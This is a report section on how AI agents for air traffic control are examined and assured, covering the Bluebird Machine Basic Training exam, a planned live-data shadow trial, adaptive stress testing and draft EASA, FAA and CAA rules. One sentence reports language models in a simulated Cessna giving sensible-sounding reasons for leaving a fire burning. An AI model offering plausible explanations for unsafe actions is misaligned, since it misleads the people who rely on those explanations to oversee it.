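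*Human-in-the-Loop Testing* (the Bluebird study of agents and human examiners) checks the twin against the simulators at NATS's training college. The researchers fed the twin clearances that trainee controllers had issued on the simulators, then compared the aircraft's paths in the two systems. In three exam exercises, the average horizontal error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles. Between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically of their simulator paths. Instructors thought errors within these limits were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. The researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

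This comparison between two simulators is good evidence that the exam exercises stayed intact in the move to new software, but it doesn't show that real aircraft would follow the same paths.

### An exam for machines

The same study, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, introduces Machine Basic Training, an exam for agents adapted from the first course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. The human course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Its content follows requirements set by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

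The Bluebird team spent a year adapting the course in workshops with controllers and instructors. Trainees are graded on six competencies, and agents on four: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The team left radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake, for later.

Agents can practise on the training exercises without limit, but the exam exercises stay hidden. The exam consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency on a four-level scale and explains the grades in a written report. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can forgive an isolated slip but fail an agent for a repeated flaw.

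Two agents have taken the exam, and neither is a language model. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and improves the paths with an optimisation algorithm.

| Agent and date of exam | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
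| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The instructors' reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. In January, several aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, and Hawk's plans seemed short-term. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. By August, every aircraft reached its agreed level.

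Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor's comments record no loss of separation. NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks to them again. Suppose aircraft A is climbing towards aircraft B's level. The controller can ensure separation by clearing A to a level 1,000 feet below B. If the controller instead clears A through B's level, predicting that they will still be 10 miles apart, the plan may work every time in an exercise, but it depends on A's climb rate and the pilots' response. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation.

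Both agents would have scored perfectly in an ordinary simulation that counted only losses of separation. The exam revealed a dangerous habit in 90 minutes because experts also judged how the agents kept aircraft apart.

To measure how well instructors agree, the team also had at least seven of them independently grade 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is far better than chance, but a borderline grade could still depend on the instructor. Instructors agreed as closely when grading agents as when grading trainees.

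Hawk's improvement from January to August may slightly overstate its progress. The August exam seems to have reused January's three exercises, and by then the developers had detailed reports on what went wrong in them.

Time pressure also affected the results. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, NATS researcher Richard Cannon explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes this to limited processing power rather than the agent's method. But an agent that can't plan well in the time the traffic allows can't yet do the job, and a language model that reasons at length would have the same difficulty.

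### Whether a pass predicts rare failures

By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation gives an upper bound of two losses an hour. An exam of this length provides no useful evidence about failures that happen once in a million hours.

Short exams work better for people because examiners already know a great deal about people. A trainee who handles three crossing conflicts correctly will probably handle a fourth, and instructors who have watched hundreds of trainees know the mistakes they make. The college also observes each trainee for five months, and those who pass must complete further training before they can get a licence.

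Passing a test once is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a person, because a model may fail in ways that no trainee does. It might resolve a difficult conflict and then give the clearance to the wrong callsign. It might also do well in one run and badly in the next, as even the best model did on some of the cockpit tasks.

Exams for people also leave out abilities that examiners can take for granted. For example, most do not test whether a candidate can improvise when equipment malfunctions and no procedure applies. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or defined procedure.

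Machine Basic Training also omits several tasks that matter for A and B: applying the rule on eastbound and westbound levels, resolving conflicts by arrangement with neighbouring sectors, and verifying the reported height of an aircraft arriving from another unit. Because the last of these, a premise check, is not tested, an agent could get full marks and still trust a faulty altitude report.

A pass is best treated as a minimum requirement for further tests. A failure is more informative, because an agent that repeatedly issues clearances that work only if nothing goes wrong should not be used with live traffic.

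### The live-data trial planned for 2026

Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America* that Project Bluebird planned a trial with live data, called a shadow trial, as its next step in 2026. An agent would receive the same real-time information as the controllers at Swanwick, who handle much of Britain's airspace. It would send its instructions only to simulated aircraft in the digital twin, and data could flow out of the operations room but not back in. Researchers would then compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers.

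In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

It is unclear whether the live-data trial has taken place, and no results are public. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, covers the project's prizes and aims but mentions no live trial. Cannon refers in his interview to an "agent's live trial", but he appears to mean the college exam. NATS (2026) reports one practical use of the twin, in which a platform based on it helped to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

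Even a successful shadow trial would provide limited evidence. A month of continuous traffic with 20 aircraft amounts to 14,400 flight hours, so a trial with no failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 4,800 flight hours. The trial also relies on simulation once the agent's instructions differ from the human controller's. If the agent turns aircraft A to the right while the controller leaves it on course, radar can't show where A would have gone, so the twin has to predict what happens next.

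A shadow trial is valuable mainly because it uses live data, which contain gaps, delays and odd requests that nobody thought to simulate. A trial would show how often premise checks fail on such data and how often an interlock would refuse the agent's proposals. Both events are common enough to measure in a month.

### Searching for likely failures

If random testing rarely produces a failure, developers can search for one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely way a system can fail in simulation.

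Likelihood matters because almost any system fails if circumstances are bad enough. A simulated pilot could ignore every instruction and steer towards another aircraft until they collide, but engineers would learn little from that.

The method treats everything the system doesn't control as a disturbance, such as wind, radar errors or a slow pilot. At each step t, the simulator assigns a probability to the disturbance xₜ, given the present situation sₜ. The probability of a whole scenario is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

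log P(scenario) = log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + …

A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances. It scores well when the scenario ends in failure and the disturbances are likely ones, so it learns to cause failures with the most ordinary events it can find. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the most promising branches, but still tries neglected ones.

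Suppose A's pilots take more than 60 seconds to respond in one encounter out of 50, and the radar misses an update in one out of 100. Each is harmless alone, but together they make A's climb too late. If the two are independent, both happen in one encounter out of 5,000. Random testing would need an average of 5,000 simulations to produce this failure. Adaptive stress testing should find it sooner, and should rank it above a less likely scenario, such as one where B climbs without clearance, if that happens only once in a million encounters.

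Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, looking for near mid-air collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft, and reported the results to its development team. They also developed a version that runs two systems in parallel and looks for scenarios in which only one fails, and used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. This version would be just as useful after a model update, for finding what the new model gets wrong that the old one got right.

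The search treats the system as a black box, so it could be applied to a language model. But it has to replay a scenario exactly, which it does by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A hosted model that gives different replies to the same prompt would break the replay. Developers would have to make the model's sampling repeatable or treat its replies as another disturbance. The search also can't rank failures caused by wording as it ranks those caused by wind, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely a pilot is to phrase a request in a particular way.

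Adaptive stress testing also can't show that an agent is safe. Lee and colleagues contrast it with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model of a system contains no failures but is hard to apply to large, complicated systems. An interlock is small enough to verify formally, but a language model is better suited to stress testing. A hundred thousand stress tests without a failure would be encouraging, but developers couldn't use that number in the rule of three, which assumes that the trials are a random sample.

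### European rules in preparation

Because no test can establish such low failure rates directly, regulators ask for evidence about how developers built a system as well as how it performed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting such requirements for machine learning. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's 2025 proposal as the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across all aviation sectors.

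EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes the decisions. At Level 2 it decides and acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A language model that suggests clearances to a controller would be at Level 1, and one that issues clearances under a controller's supervision would be at Level 2.

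EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, lists its recent work:

| EASA document | Date | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft |

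Comments on the last of these closed on 12 August 2026, according to EASA's announcement (2026). The concept papers are non-binding guidance.

The November 2025 proposal is the one intended to become regulation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal gives guidance on making AI trustworthy in line with the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The proposal is generic, but Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply it to each area of aviation. EASA expects to amend the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing, among others. Its September 2026 list does not include the second proposal, so an air traffic agent still has no specific European rules to meet.

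The 2026 draft brings large language models into scope and may allow off-the-shelf models, but only under strict limits on how critical their function is, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft's opening chapters. Aircraft separation is among the most critical functions in air traffic control.

The same summary describes two ideas that could help an agent's developers. The first is to run systems in "shadow operations" to build up experience before they have any authority, much as Project Bluebird planned. The second is to allow a slightly lower level of assurance for a system that has been shown to make operations safer overall, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

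### The United States, the joint standard and Britain

Neogi and colleagues quote an American rule that requires the behaviour of installed aircraft equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" and the crew to be able to intervene. A language model would struggle to meet this requirement. Another rule limits how often equipment may enter a state that could lead to the loss of the aircraft. These rules cover equipment on board, not software in a control centre, but they give an idea of what the FAA expects.

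The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but does not provide a route to approval for any particular system. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. The FAA's planning tool SMART fits that approach because it only advises staff.

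The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States have jointly drafted a process for developing machine learning systems, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It focuses on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, so it offers no route for systems that learn in operation. Such a standard matters when regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules, as the FAA does with existing standards for aircraft systems.

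Most language models are frozen in this sense, since their weights don't change between conversations. But the 2024 agent with an experience library wrote notes after each conflict and used them in later ones, so its behaviour changed in service even with fixed weights. A cautious regulator would treat such a library as learning in operation, and a developer could avoid the problem by freezing the library too.

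The requirements of Britain's CAA shape the course on which Machine Basic Training is based, but a machine that passed the exam would not receive a licence. The Bluebird researchers plan to discuss more formal assurance frameworks with the regulator. NATS's Marc Thomas told Karp and Iannotta that he wants regulators to start thinking about higher levels of automation now, because otherwise they may never write the rules.

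### The hardest duties for a language model

EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific regulators suggests questions to ask anyone seeking approval for an AI system. The developer of a language-model agent would find several of them hard to answer.

Probably the most difficult question to answer is how the training data were selected and labelled, and whether they represent the intended use. EASA holds that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and process that produced it. A developer who rents a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what it was trained on, and a developer who fine-tunes one can document only the last stage of training. Sharifi and colleagues could account for all 38,000 of their drone situations, but not for the text Qwen-Math-7B was trained on before fine-tuning.

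EASA also expects a clear description of the conditions the system is meant to work in. For an airspace sector, these can include the number of aircraft, the state of the radar and the weather. Spoken language is harder to specify because a pilot can say anything. Developers could use other software to convert speech into a fixed set of messages before it reaches the agent, but they would then have to assure that conversion too, and the agent would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

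Explanations must suit the person who receives them. Language models generate fluent explanations on request, but in the simulated Cessna they produced sensible-sounding reasons for leaving a fire burning.

EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Giving a controller in a busy sector 50 seconds to review A's climb would do little to show that it is.

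In the paper, EASA suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool can be trusted, if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". It is unclear whether this would extend to an agent that issues clearances. An interlock that checks only the distance between aircraft doesn't fully verify a clearance, since the clearance could still send aircraft A into a storm. A model that only picks from a solver's list of checked options comes closest to meeting EASA's condition.
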